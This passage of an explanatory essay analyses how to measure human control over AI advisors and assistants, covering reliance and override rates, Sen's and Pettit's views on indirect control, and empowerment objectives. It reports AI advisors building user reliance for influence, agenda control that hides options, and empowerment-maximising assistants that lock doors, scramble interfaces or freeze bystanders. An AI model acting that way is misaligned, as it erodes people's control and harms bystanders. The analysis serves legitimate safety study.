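The incentive first appears in 16-round sessions, where its effect is very small. The optimal advisor sends one such message, and reliance rises from 0 to 1%. A second message, sent a round later, would lose the advisor more than it gained. Long relationships are more worrying. Under Oberman's formulas, with the same numbers but no end to the session and no fading, the advisor builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops at about 47%. If it discounts the future by only 0.5% per round, it builds reliance for 298 rounds and stops at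 about 95%, which is the driver's level.

Low reliance on the day of release is weak evidence of low reliance a year later, because the advisor's messages change it in the meantime. Checking messages one at a time doesn't help either, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do. Oberman considers two safeguards that work from outside the conversation. A cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough, at least every 15 rounds in the example, removes its incentive to build reliance, provided the wipe also returns the person's reliance to zero. Neither safeguard undoes what the advisor has already brought about, and both make good advice less useful by limiting the memory or influence it depends on.

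### Counting overrides

The driver's 95% and the numbers in Oberman's example are assumptions. For real people, someone has to measure reliance. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles. He cares mainly about trends. Handing any one decision to an AI may be sensible, but millions of such handovers could leave no human really deciding anything. The interview gives no override rates. It describes "agency audits", still in development, that would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

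A low override rate doesn't by itself show that a driver lacks control. The driver overrides the assistant on 35 of 800 trips, or 4.4%. Another driver might always take the route they want, and happen to want route 1 on 765 of 800 trips. They would have the same override rate, but if they had wanted a different route on any trip, they would have taken it. Override rates can also fall because the advice is getting better. If the assistant learned to recommend whatever route the driver wanted, the driver would never override it and would always get their way.

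The two drivers differ on mornings when they want a route other than route 1. The first then overrides the assistant 5% of the time, and the second always does. To detect this, a researcher would have to record what each driver wants before the assistant names a route. Boudreaux's habit of laying out their own ideas before asking the model anything, for fear of accepting whatever it offers, would produce such a record. The researcher could also have the assistant name a route at random each day. The first driver would take the named route about 96% of the time, and the second would take it only when it matched the route they wanted.

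Even a careful override study would miss what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which the AI shapes the options people see. Suppose the assistant lists three of the eight routes and the driver picks freely among them every morning, so there is no single recommendation to override. A driver who knows about the other five routes can still take them, but one who doesn't has 1.58 bits of choice instead of 3, and neither that driver nor anyone counting overrides would notice the missing routes.

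### Is following good advice a loss of control?

The driver might object to the whole analysis. They want to get to work, route 1 is usually the best way there, and they follow the assistant because it has traffic information. A patient who takes a doctor's advice, or a tourist who hires a guide, hasn't given up control of their life. On this view, the 95% reflects the driver's good judgement.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways a person can be decisive about something, as Pettit (2001) explains in *Capability and Freedom*. With direct control, the person's own choice settles what happens. With indirect control, what the person would have chosen settles it, even if somebody else does the choosing. In Sen's example, doctors think a treatment would improve an unconscious patient's chances, but they withhold it because the patient would not have wanted it. Sen held that this serves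 the patient's liberty, and wrote that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

If Sen is right, the driver need not lose anything by following advice. Suppose the assistant works out which route the driver wants each morning and recommends it. The driver follows the advice on 95% of mornings, as before, and takes the same route on their own initiative on the other 5%. They always get the route they want, and goal dependence is 3 bits. The difference from the earlier version is that the advice now responds to the driver's wishes.

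The original assistant fails this test because it recommends route 1 whatever the driver wants. The driver gets route 1 on mornings when they want it, but this isn't indirect control. Pettit argues that a preference is decisive only if it would have prevailed whatever its content, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. So a driver who follows good advice can still have control if, had they wanted something different, the advice would have changed or they would have stopped following it.

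The result still depends on which wishes we vary. If the driver only wants to arrive early, their preferred route is just a guess about traffic, and an assistant with better information serves them well by overruling it. We should therefore test what would happen if they cared about something else, such as scenery or avoiding motorways. An assistant that always recommended the fastest road would fail this test, though it would pass one that varied only the driver's guesses about traffic.

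Goal dependence and Harms's measure also disagree about indirect control. The queen's face-reading servants bring whatever she would have chosen, so her dinner depends completely on her wishes and Sen's kind of liberty seems secure, but her power on Harms's formula is 0. Harms intended this result, reasoning that a person whose actions have no effect is powerless even if they get everything they want. The unconscious patient, who can't act at all, would also score 0. People who share Sen's reaction to the hospital case will think that score is wrong for the patient, though they may feel less sure about a queen whose orders nobody obeys.

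Even advice that responds to the driver's wishes may not be enough for Pettit. He also requires that a person's getting what they prefer not depend on the goodwill of somebody who could withdraw it. Sen did not state this requirement, but Pettit thinks Sen's argument supports it. The considerate assistant could start recommending other routes tomorrow, and at 95% reliance the driver would mostly go along. Their guaranteed chance of the wanted route is still 5%, the same as with the assistant that always recommends route 1. But Pettit also allows for control in the background, where a person lets an arrangement run because it gives them what they want and would change it if it stopped. A driver who glances at the map now and then and would drop the assistant after a few bad mornings has that kind of control, but a driver who can no longer find the way alone may not.

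The driver's 3 bits still have some value. In standard economic theory, removing options that a consumer wasn't going to choose leaves them no worse off. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, replied that whether losing options harms someone's interests is a separate question from whether it reduces their freedom. If the city closed every road except route 1, the driver's commute would change on only 35 of 800 trips, but they would also lose the ability to change their mind about the assistant. Empowerment captures that loss, although it counts a route that nobody would ever want to take just as much as any other.

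## What does an AI do when told to maximise a person's empowerment?

Counting unwanted options does little harm when people use empowerment only to describe a situation. It matters more when engineers train an AI to increase empowerment, because adding unwanted options may be easier than opening up the ones people want.

Engineers have good reason to train an assistant only to increase a person's influence, because it then doesn't have to guess what the person wants. An assistant that guesses wrong may do damage by pursuing the wrong goal effectively. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to raising a child, where a good parent equips the child to make choices instead of prescribing the best outcome. Training an assistant to earn approval is also a problem, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations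 with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

### Why a maximiser finds the exceptions

Suppose a home robot can arrange a house in 1,000 ways. In 999 of them, the resident's empowerment and their chances of getting what they want rise and fall together. In the last one, empowerment is higher than in any other, but the resident can't get anything they want. A robot that maximises empowerment will always choose that arrangement. A researcher who checks 50 arrangements at random has a 5% chance of seeing it, and will probably report that empowerment is an excellent guide to whether residents can get what they want.

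Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this pattern to define reward hacking. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true aim under some ordinary behaviour, as average speed does with short commutes among human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when maximising the proxy gives a worse result, by the true aim, than the ordinary behaviour did. They found this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in the training of language models on human feedback. In each case the correlation held at first but broke down under optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the breakdown in language models to strong optimisation pushing a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the proxy, where the proxy is least reliable.

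### From goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show where empowerment can come apart from what a person wants by putting four quantities in order:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal dependence ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

In their model, a person has one of N equally likely goals, keeps it for T steps, and sees the state of the world after each step. The outcome is the whole path of states. Realised influence is the information that the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, carries into that path:

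Realised influence = Σ_t I(A₁…A_t ; S_t | S₀…S_{t−1})

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, S_t, to an observer who has seen all earlier states. Information theorists call the sum directed information.

Empowerment is the largest value this sum can take across all the ways the person could act, including ways that depend on what happens. The person's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so realised influence can't be greater than empowerment.

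Goal dependence can't exceed realised influence because a goal affects the world only through actions. The proof needs directed information because people also react to what they see. Suppose someone hopes for either sun or rain, looks outside, and cheers if they got it. The cheer and the sky together reveal the hope, though neither the hope nor the cheer affected the weather. Directed information counts only the link between an action and the states that come after it. Any influence that remains once the goal is known comes from randomness in how the person pursues it, for example when they explore or toss a coin. If the person always acts the same way for a given goal in a given situation, goal dependence and realised influence are equal.

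The floor comes from another guessing game. An onlooker watches the path and guesses that the person wanted whatever goal the path achieved. If no path can achieve two goals, the guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals on average. Let e be 1 minus that average. Fano's inequality then gives, in the simplest version:

Floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

If people have four possible goals and reach them 90% of the time, goal dependence must be at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. If they do no better than chance, the minimum is 0. The attainment figures come from a power metric that combines a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals (Heitzig and Potham, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026).

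High attainment therefore guarantees substantial goal dependence, realised influence and empowerment. None of those three guarantees attainment.

### The toggle board

A hall has four rooms leading off it and a board of seven on-off switches that control nothing. A person in the hall wants to enter one particular room and has three steps to do it. At each step they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. Once inside a room, they stay there. A robot that doesn't know which room they want can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and let the switches move. This example adds some details to one from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

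With the doors locked, each step has eight distinguishable results. The person can flip any of the seven switches or leave everything as it was by waiting or trying a locked door. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths. No step is random, so empowerment is log₂ 512, or 9 bits.

When the doors are unlocked, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That gives 12 + 1 = 13 paths, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

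A robot that maximises empowerment therefore locks the doors. Someone who wants room 2 tries door 2 three times and can't get in, and someone who wants room 3 can't get in either. The person's path is the same whatever they want, so goal dependence is 0, and attainment is 0 for every goal. If the doors had been unlocked, the person would have walked straight into the room they wanted, so attainment would have been 1 for every goal and goal dependence would have been 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

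The gap widens with more time. Over ten steps, the person has 30 bits of empowerment in the locked hall and about 5.4 in the unlocked one, because each extra step multiplies the number of switch patterns by eight but adds only four new ways to enter a room. The result also holds if only the final state counts, as in the original definition of empowerment, instead of the whole path. After three steps, the person can leave the board in 64 different patterns (6 bits) if the doors are locked, but can end in only five places (2.32 bits) if they are unlocked.

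The person could use the switches to signal which room they want. This would raise goal dependence to as much as 2 bits, but the doors would stay locked.

An engineer could fix the example by leaving the switches out of the outcome, so that the locked hall would score 0. But the engineer would have to know that the person doesn't care about the switches, and the appeal of empowerment was that nobody had to know what the person cares about. Real environments are full of details like these switches. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. However, the switches are worthless only for the four goals on the list. A person who wanted to make a pattern on the board would be better off with the doors locked.

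Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores only at the starting state, while a working robot would add up scores over time. Adding them up would favour the locked doors even more here, because a person who has entered a room has no influence left. Myers and colleagues consider this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of their approach. For example, a family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

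### The scrambled interface

A robot that maximised goal dependence would unlock the doors, but it could fail in another way. The earlier two-goal interface works 90% of the time and otherwise shows the same failure for both goals. If its wires were swapped, a person pursuing A would get B whenever the interface worked, and vice versa. An onlooker who knew about the swap could still work out the goal unless the interface failed, so the outcome would still carry 0.9 bits about the goal. Attainment would fall from 0.9 to 0, and the floor from 0.531 bits to 0.

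The commuter whose car shifted every request by one route had the same problem, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it is general. Each goal leads to some distribution of outcomes, and scrambling reassigns these distributions among the goals. If all the goals are equally likely, the average distribution doesn't change, so its uncertainty doesn't either. The average uncertainty once the goal is known also stays the same, and so does the difference between the two uncertainties. Scrambling also leaves empowerment and the total variation distance between two actions unchanged, because neither formula depends on which outcome the person wanted.

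| Arrangement | Empowerment (bits) | Goal dependence (bits) | Floor from attainment (bits) | Goal attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, doors locked | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, doors unlocked | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-goal interface, working | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Two-goal interface, scrambled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The scrambled interface is as much a problem for counterfactual measures as for information theory. Whenever it delivers anything, the outcome would have been different had the person wanted something else, but it is never what they want. A counterfactual measure can avoid this problem if it scores outcomes by the person's own values, as Harms's formula does. If each goal is worth 1 to the person who holds it, their power is 0.45 with the working interface and −0.45 with the scrambled one, where they would do better by acting on somebody else's wishes.

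A robot that maximises goal dependence is indifferent between a working interface and a scrambled one if they are equally reliable, but it will choose the scrambled one if that is even slightly more reliable. For example, if the working interface fails 10% of the time and the scrambled one fails 5% of the time, the scrambled one carries 0.95 bits and the working one only 0.90.

The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, but in practice they might notice the swap and start asking for the opposite of what they want, which would restore their 90%. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) uses people's reactions to solve a similar problem with keyboards. Shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information passes from keypress to letter, but it confuses the typist, who presses keys more erratically. The training objective therefore rewards interfaces on which people give varied commands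 overall but predictable ones in any given situation. Across 540,000 recorded examples of people using keyboards and eye trackers, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. The method works only if bad interfaces make people erratic. A user who keeps confidently pressing the wrong key would not lower the score, but their measured attainment would fall to 0.

### How often the measures agree in random environments

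An assistant will rarely meet a hall designed to fool it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' 1,000 random environments show how the measures compare when they aren't set up to conflict. The order of the four quantities held in all 50,000 states, and the lower bound guaranteed a little over half of the average goal dependence.

The person had one of five goals, so an onlooker started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which it was. Most of that uncertainty remained after the onlooker saw the outcome: 1.69 bits because different actions often led to the same outcome, and another 0.14 because different goals sometimes called for the same action.

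The researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of states in the same order and −1 if they always disagree. The correlation between empowerment and goal dependence averaged 0.751, which means they ordered about 88% of pairs the same way. It averaged 0.619 between goal dependence and the floor, and 0.581 between empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and goal dependence picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, compared with 41.8% for goal dependence and the floor. Many of the disagreements between empowerment and goal dependence were narrow, since the state with the most goal dependence ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. These two measures agreed less in larger environments, with a correlation of 0.863 for four actions and three outcomes but 0.700 for twelve actions and eight outcomes.

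These figures probably make empowerment look safer than it is. Every outcome in the simulations was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches that could raise the score. The simulated person also always took the action most likely to bring about what they wanted, so nothing was scrambled. The simulated states were drawn at random, but an AI that can change its environment could create either problem while looking for a higher score.

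### Assistants that help one person at another's expense

Researchers have trained assistants on versions of empowerment since at least 2020. That year, in *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues used a shortcut in which they simulated a person moving at random and rewarded the assistant for making the person's final positions more varied. Myers and colleagues replaced this with "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actual behaviour carries about future states, which is close to realised influence. When their assistant helped a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen in the video game *Overcooked*, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the older shortcut.

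Using the person's actual behaviour would solve the problem with the toggle board, since a person who only tries doors has no realised influence when the doors are locked and 2 bits when they are unlocked. But the assistant has to know how the person behaves. If it assumes that they choose among their twelve actions at random, the locked hall scores 7.85 bits and the unlocked one 3.35, so the assistant keeps the doors locked. Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do by their own goals, but they assume that those goals are spread evenly over all possible states. In the hall, the person would have to care about patterns of switches as much as about rooms.

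All of these tests involved one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second person. Its simple grid worlds contain walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a "user" whom the assistant should empower, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some layouts they must touch a key first. Both can stand on the goal at once, so they don't need to compete.

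The researchers first trained the two simulated people to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which couldn't see anyone's goal, on one of four scores for the user:

- an estimate of empowerment that assumes the user moves at random
- the variety of final positions, as in the 2020 shortcut
- the number of squares the user can reach
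- the entropy of the user's position after a set number of steps

The paper tests each score in four example grids that give the assistant different abilities. In every combination, the bystander lost influence as the user gained it. The paper shows the size of the losses only in charts, but reports that the effects were consistent and statistically significant for all four scores.

In the first grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes next to it. It freed the user from a corner by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed. It never pulled the box back, although the user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside. The user's score doesn't include bystanders, so blocking one doesn't lower it.

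Limiting the assistant's actions didn't protect the bystander. When the assistant could only push boxes, it helped the user less, but the bystander lost about as much as before. In another grid, the assistant had no body and could move any box, and the bystander was still worse off. When the researchers also let the assistant freeze the bystander for four steps, it did so more and more often during training. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander may be less likely to get in the user's way.

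The result depended heavily on the layout. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals, and the bystander lost influence in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. All 110 versions kept the same narrow hallway and started the user in a tight corner, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 revision of the study that found measurable losses for bystanders in 27–56% of computer-generated environments.

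The most obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this raised the bystander's empowerment in about half and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell compared with an assistant that served the user alone. In the original layout, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

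Whether the user's loss counts against the remedy depends on whom the assistant should serve. A hospital might accept a robot that helps a nurse a little less if it stops blocking patients in corridors. An assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment could still take two bits from the bystander to give the user three, though these grids may not have exposed that weakness. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues expect to be difficult with many people around.

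### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then takes a direction the programmer didn't want. The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable code and more when they reach a real decision, so a good assistant should write the predictable part and then stop.

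To teach the assistant this, the researchers cut each existing program off at a random point. A language model then estimated how probable the rest of the program was, word by word. They trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulated tests. This relates to empowerment because the information that a programmer's next word carries about the future program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. If the next word is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence by writing it.

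A second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was, on average, nearly three times as high with the new assistant as with assistants fine-tuned without the stopping rule. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary model, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary model's, and deleted less of what they accepted.

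These results are encouraging, but the assistant had little opportunity to exploit the measure during training, because it learned to imitate existing programs and never searched freely for ways to raise a programmer's empowerment. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a similar restraint against reward hacking. They penalise a system for straying far from ordinary behaviour, and prove that a suitable penalty can improve results on the true aim. An assistant that could reorganise a whole software project to maximise the programmer's influence would be a harder test.

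The stopping rule has a problem similar to that of the useless switches. A variable's name is hard to predict, so the rule counts it as a decision for the programmer, even though the program runs the same whatever the name is. This only makes the programmer type a few extra characters. The experiments involved only one programmer at a time, so they couldn't show whether making one person's work easier would make a colleague's harder.

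## Can an agent with few options make the biggest difference?

A programmer can name a variable in thousands of ways, but has only two options when a prompt asks whether to delete the company's database. If every name counts as a different outcome, naming the variable has far more empowerment. This follows from a limit on what one choice can convey. An outcome can't reveal more about an action than an onlooker didn't already know:

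I(A;Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ n

Here n is the number of actions, and H(A) reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely. A single choice between two actions therefore gives an agent at most 1 bit of empowerment, however much depends on it.

### A breaker and a paint chart

Suppose an operator controls a single breaker, and opening it cuts the power to a million homes. The operator has two options and 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose a designer picks the paint for an office wall from a chart of 1,024 colours. If every colour gives a visibly different wall, the designer has 10 bits of empowerment.

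The operator's empowerment is still 1 bit if we describe the outcome home by home instead of as "power on" or "power off". If we write 1 for a lit home and 0 for a dark one, the outcome for a million households is a string of a million digits. There are 2^1,000,000 conceivable strings, but the operator can produce only two of them, all ones and all zeros. Calculating empowerment for each home separately and adding up the results would give a million bits, but it would count the same bit a million times.

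A finer description does help if single observations are unreliable. If each home's meter shows the wrong state 10% of the time, one meter provides about 0.53 bits of information about the breaker. All the meters together provide very close to 1 bit, but they can't provide more than that.

Total variation distance doesn't put the operator first either. If the breaker and the paint are both reliable, the distance between the operator's two actions is 1, and so is the distance between any two colours. The formula contains only probabilities, so the result is the same however much the outcomes matter. To include the stakes, we need a function v that scores each outcome:

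Largest difference in value = max over a, a′ of |E[v(Y) | a] − E[v(Y) | a′]|

If v is the number of homes with power, the operator scores 1,000,000 and the designer 0. An outage might cost each household $20, and the best colour might be worth $500 more to the office than the worst. If v is money, the operator then scores $20 million and the designer $500.

The difference in expected value between two actions can't exceed the total variation distance between their outcome distributions multiplied by the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes. Large stakes can therefore make up for a small shift in probabilities. A breaker that worked only one time in a hundred would give the operator about 0.005 bits of empowerment, but opening it would add $200,000 to the expected cost.

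Someone has to supply v, though. Ji and colleagues prove how far a measure without v can be trusted. They consider an agent that has learned a set of behaviours and picks the best one after finding out what each state is worth. If there are finitely many states, and the worth of each is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the agent's average payoff is at least an amount proportional to the information its behaviours carry. Even then, a state with more empowerment can have a lower average payoff. In one of their examples, an agent that can reach two states reliably has more empowerment than one that can reach three less reliably, but its average payoff is lower.

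The guarantee fails when some differences between states matter much more than others, as with power and paint. Information can then be arbitrarily large while the payoff stays close to zero. This can also happen in a continuous world where value changes smoothly, because any number of distinguishable results can fit into a tiny region. For example, a chart of 1,024 nearly identical whites would give the designer 10 bits if an instrument could tell them apart.

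### An agent with only one action

An agent with only one action can have at most log₂ 1, or 0 bits, of empowerment. A dam without gates can only hold back a river, so its empowerment is 0, the same as a collapsed dam's, even if a town depends on it. Salge and colleagues write that, from the standpoint of empowerment, a score of 0 is equivalent to the agent's death.

Tsiokos included a one-action system in his simulations to guard against mistaking motion for control. Its state kept changing, but its empowerment was 0 over one, two and three steps.

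The number of actions a piece of software has is less obvious. Suppose a fixed program runs a chemical plant by setting a valve to one of eight positions. If an analyst counts each position as an action, the program can have up to 3 bits of empowerment. But the code allows only one command for each sensor reading, so an analyst who treats the code as fixed will find one option and 0 bits.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the first kind of figure potential empowerment and the second actual empowerment. Their example is a footballer in front of an open goal who could send the ball in many directions but wants to score. They also calculate potential empowerment for a simulated agent in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which side holds cheese. The other side holds an electric shock, and the agent can't leave either side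 once it has entered.

At first the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, because left and right offer the same even odds, so they count as one option. After it visits the cue, all three moves have different, predictable results, so it has log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. Once it enters either side, it has 0 bits, because no move changes anything. An agent that likes cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 throughout.

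### Three baselines

Whether a one-action agent makes a difference depends on the baseline for comparison, which can be another action the agent could have taken, a default action, or the agent's absence.

Suppose the plant's program keeps a tank at a safe pressure. On standby, the plant shuts down cleanly and loses $100,000 of production a day. If the program disappeared while the plant was running, the tank would burst and cause $50 million of damage. The operator at the power company leaves the breaker closed, as usual.

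| Baseline | What would change for the operator | What would change for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Another action | A million homes would lose power | Nothing to compare, as it has no other action |
| Default | Nothing, if the default is to leave the breaker closed | The plant would lose $100,000 of production a day |
| Absence | Nothing, since the breaker would stay closed | The tank would burst, causing $50 million of damage |

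With another action as the baseline, only the operator makes a difference. With absence as the baseline, only the program does.

Standby is a disputable default because an engineer can put the program on standby, but the program can't do so itself. If the default has to be something the program could do, it can only be what the program is already doing, so the difference is 0. Oberman's measure of an advisor's power avoids this problem because its default is what the person would have done without the advice.

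The dam's absence can also mean two different things. If the dam vanished tonight, the water behind it would destroy the town. If nobody had ever built it, the town might stand on higher ground, and the river might flood only a few fields each spring. An emergency planner needs the first comparison, and someone deciding whether to dam a similar valley needs the second. Weber makes a related point in *Coherent Causal Control*, that the choice of starting state for a biological system depends on what the researcher is investigating.

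### Effects without control

One argument against saying that a dam controls a river is that control requires being able to steer. The dam holds back the same water whether the town has a flood or a drought, and it can't do anything else.

The dam is still a cause of what happens downstream. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the central idea of manipulability theories is that if one thing causes another, manipulating the first in the right way should change the second. The dam passes this test, but someone else has to manipulate it. An owner who can keep or remove the dam has two options and 1 bit of empowerment, so on this view the owner has control.

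People who judge dangerous systems may reply that a system's effects are what count. If the plant's program has a fault, the tank bursts whether or not the program could have done anything else. A safety inspector who ranked systems by empowerment would examine a paint-mixing robot before the plant's program. This reply seems right for deciding which systems to inspect first, so the inspector should compare what happens if each system fails or disappears.

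The number of options matters more when the inspector chooses precautions. A one-action system can't respond to a barrier by trying something else, but a system with many options might find a way around it. Wilson and colleagues argue that systems with 0 bits of empowerment respond only to external controls, such as physical constraints, and that as empowerment rises, governance has to rely more on shaping what the system prefers. Their maze illustrates different levels of empowerment but doesn't test which controls work. A physical barrier can also stop a system with high empowerment if none of the system's options gets past it.

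### Switches and dials

Philosophers of biology have a similar disagreement about which causes deserve the most attention. James Woodward calls a cause specific if it has many possible settings that correspond closely to different effects. In his example, a radio's tuning dial is specific because it selects among many stations, while the on-off switch only determines whether the radio plays.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) used information theory to quantify this idea in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. Their measure is the mutual information between cause and effect when the analyst sets the cause by intervention. They show that it is well defined only once someone specifies how likely each setting of the cause is. Empowerment uses whichever probabilities give the highest result, so it is the greatest specificity an agent's actions can have.

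For a radio with eight equally likely stations, the dial carries 3 bits when the radio is on and 0 when it is off. If the radio is on half the time, the dial carries 1.5 bits on average and the switch carries 1 bit. If the radio is on only a tenth of the time, the dial carries 0.3 bits on average and the switch about 0.47. Which of the two is the more specific cause can therefore depend on how people use the radio, even though the wiring stays the same.

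The designer can select a result more finely than the operator, because the paint chart has many options and the breaker has only two settings. But flipping the breaker changes much more than switching from one color to another. These are different properties of a cause, so someone who says the designer has more control and someone who says the operator does can both be right.

A switch can also coordinate many effects. Weber's main example is insulin, which makes organs take up glucose, promotes the production of fatty acids and slows their breakdown. Together, these changes put the body in an energy-storing state. Some biological causes that coordinate effects this way are two-way switches, which would have at most 1 bit.

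Counting the effects wouldn't capture this kind of control either, because many highly connected molecules don't coordinate anything. Weber argues that the effects have to fit together so that the organism can do something, and that nobody can define this without referring to biological functions. Similarly, in the operator's case, we had to add a score for outcomes before the measure reflected what the breaker does for a million homes.

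### How the period changes the number of options

The operator has two options at any moment, but may have many more over a whole shift. If the operator can open or close the breaker at the start of each hour for ten hours, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible schedules. If the outcome is an hour-by-hour record of the power supply, the operator has 10 bits of empowerment, as many as the designer. Over a full day the operator has 24 bits, while a designer who chooses one colour a year still has 10.

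But if only the number of hours without power matters, the ten-hour shift has eleven possible results, from zero to ten, and the operator has about 3.46 bits of empowerment. If only the power supply at the end of the shift matters, the operator has 1 bit, regardless of the shift's length.

Measuring empowerment over a short period can hide a difference between two agents. Tsiokos compared two versions of a simulated world in which an agent moves left or right around a ring. In one version, the effect of a move depends on a clock, so going left and then right can lead somewhere different from going right and then left. Over one step, median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both versions. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits with the clock and 1.12 without it. Longer periods changed these figures little, and over five steps they were 1.66 and 1.07.

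Empowerment is also hard to compute over long periods. With five actions per step, ten steps allow almost 10 million sequences. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes earlier work that covered 15 steps with 12 actions each by testing a random sample of the roughly 15 quadrillion sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes another method, which keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and combines them into longer ones. When chance plays no part, leaving out sequences can only miss outcomes, so both methods may underestimate an agent's options.

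Measuring over a longer period doesn't increase the empowerment of an agent that really has only one action. A dam without gates has only one possible sequence of actions over a century, so its empowerment is still 0.

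## Who is in control when an AI only stands ready to step in?

A dam has no empowerment because it has only one action. A person with several actions can also have no empowerment, if an AI ensures that every action leads to the same outcome. When the AI never has to step in, empowerment and counterfactual measures disagree sharply about who was in control.

A shopkeeper locks her front door at six every evening. Five minutes later, the building's security AI checks the door and locks it if she hasn't. Tonight she locks up as usual and the AI does nothing. The outcome is whether the door is locked overnight.

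By almost every measure, the shopkeeper has no control. She can lock the door or leave it open, but the AI locks it if she doesn't, so her option count is 1, her empowerment is 0 bits, and the total variation distance between the outcomes of her two actions is 0. But-for dependence fails for the same reason. The AI would also have locked the door if she had wanted it open, so goal dependence is 0. Her goal attainment is 1 if she wants the door locked and 0 if she wants it open.

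Her degree of responsibility, however, is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work through a case with the same structure, in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. They remove Suzy's throw but keep Billy doing nothing, as he actually did. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw caused it to shatter. In the shop, we remove the shopkeeper's action and keep the AI doing nothing, and the door stays open. We change nothing else about what happened tonight, so k is 0 and her degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The AI's degree is 0, because the door would have been locked whether it acted or not.

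### Two models of a broken bottle

That score of 1 depends on how we model the case. Chockler and Halpern show this with a version in which both children throw and neither ever misses, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle.

Their simpler model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if either of them throws. Suzy's throw matters only if Billy doesn't throw. Billy did throw, so one fact has to change before her throw matters. That makes k equal to 1 and her degree of responsibility 1/2. Billy's is also 1/2, because nothing in the model distinguishes the rock that hit from the one that arrived too late.

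The fuller model adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. Since Suzy's rock does hit, his doesn't. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Her degree rises to 1 because nothing else had to change. Billy's falls to 0 because his throw can't break the bottle while his rock is held at not hitting it.

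A crude model of the shop records only whether the shopkeeper locks up and whether the AI is switched on, and the door ends up locked if either is true. Because the AI was on, we would have to switch it off before the shopkeeper's action mattered, so her action and the AI being on each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we add a variable for whether the AI actually turned the lock, the shopkeeper's degree is 1 and the AI's is 0.

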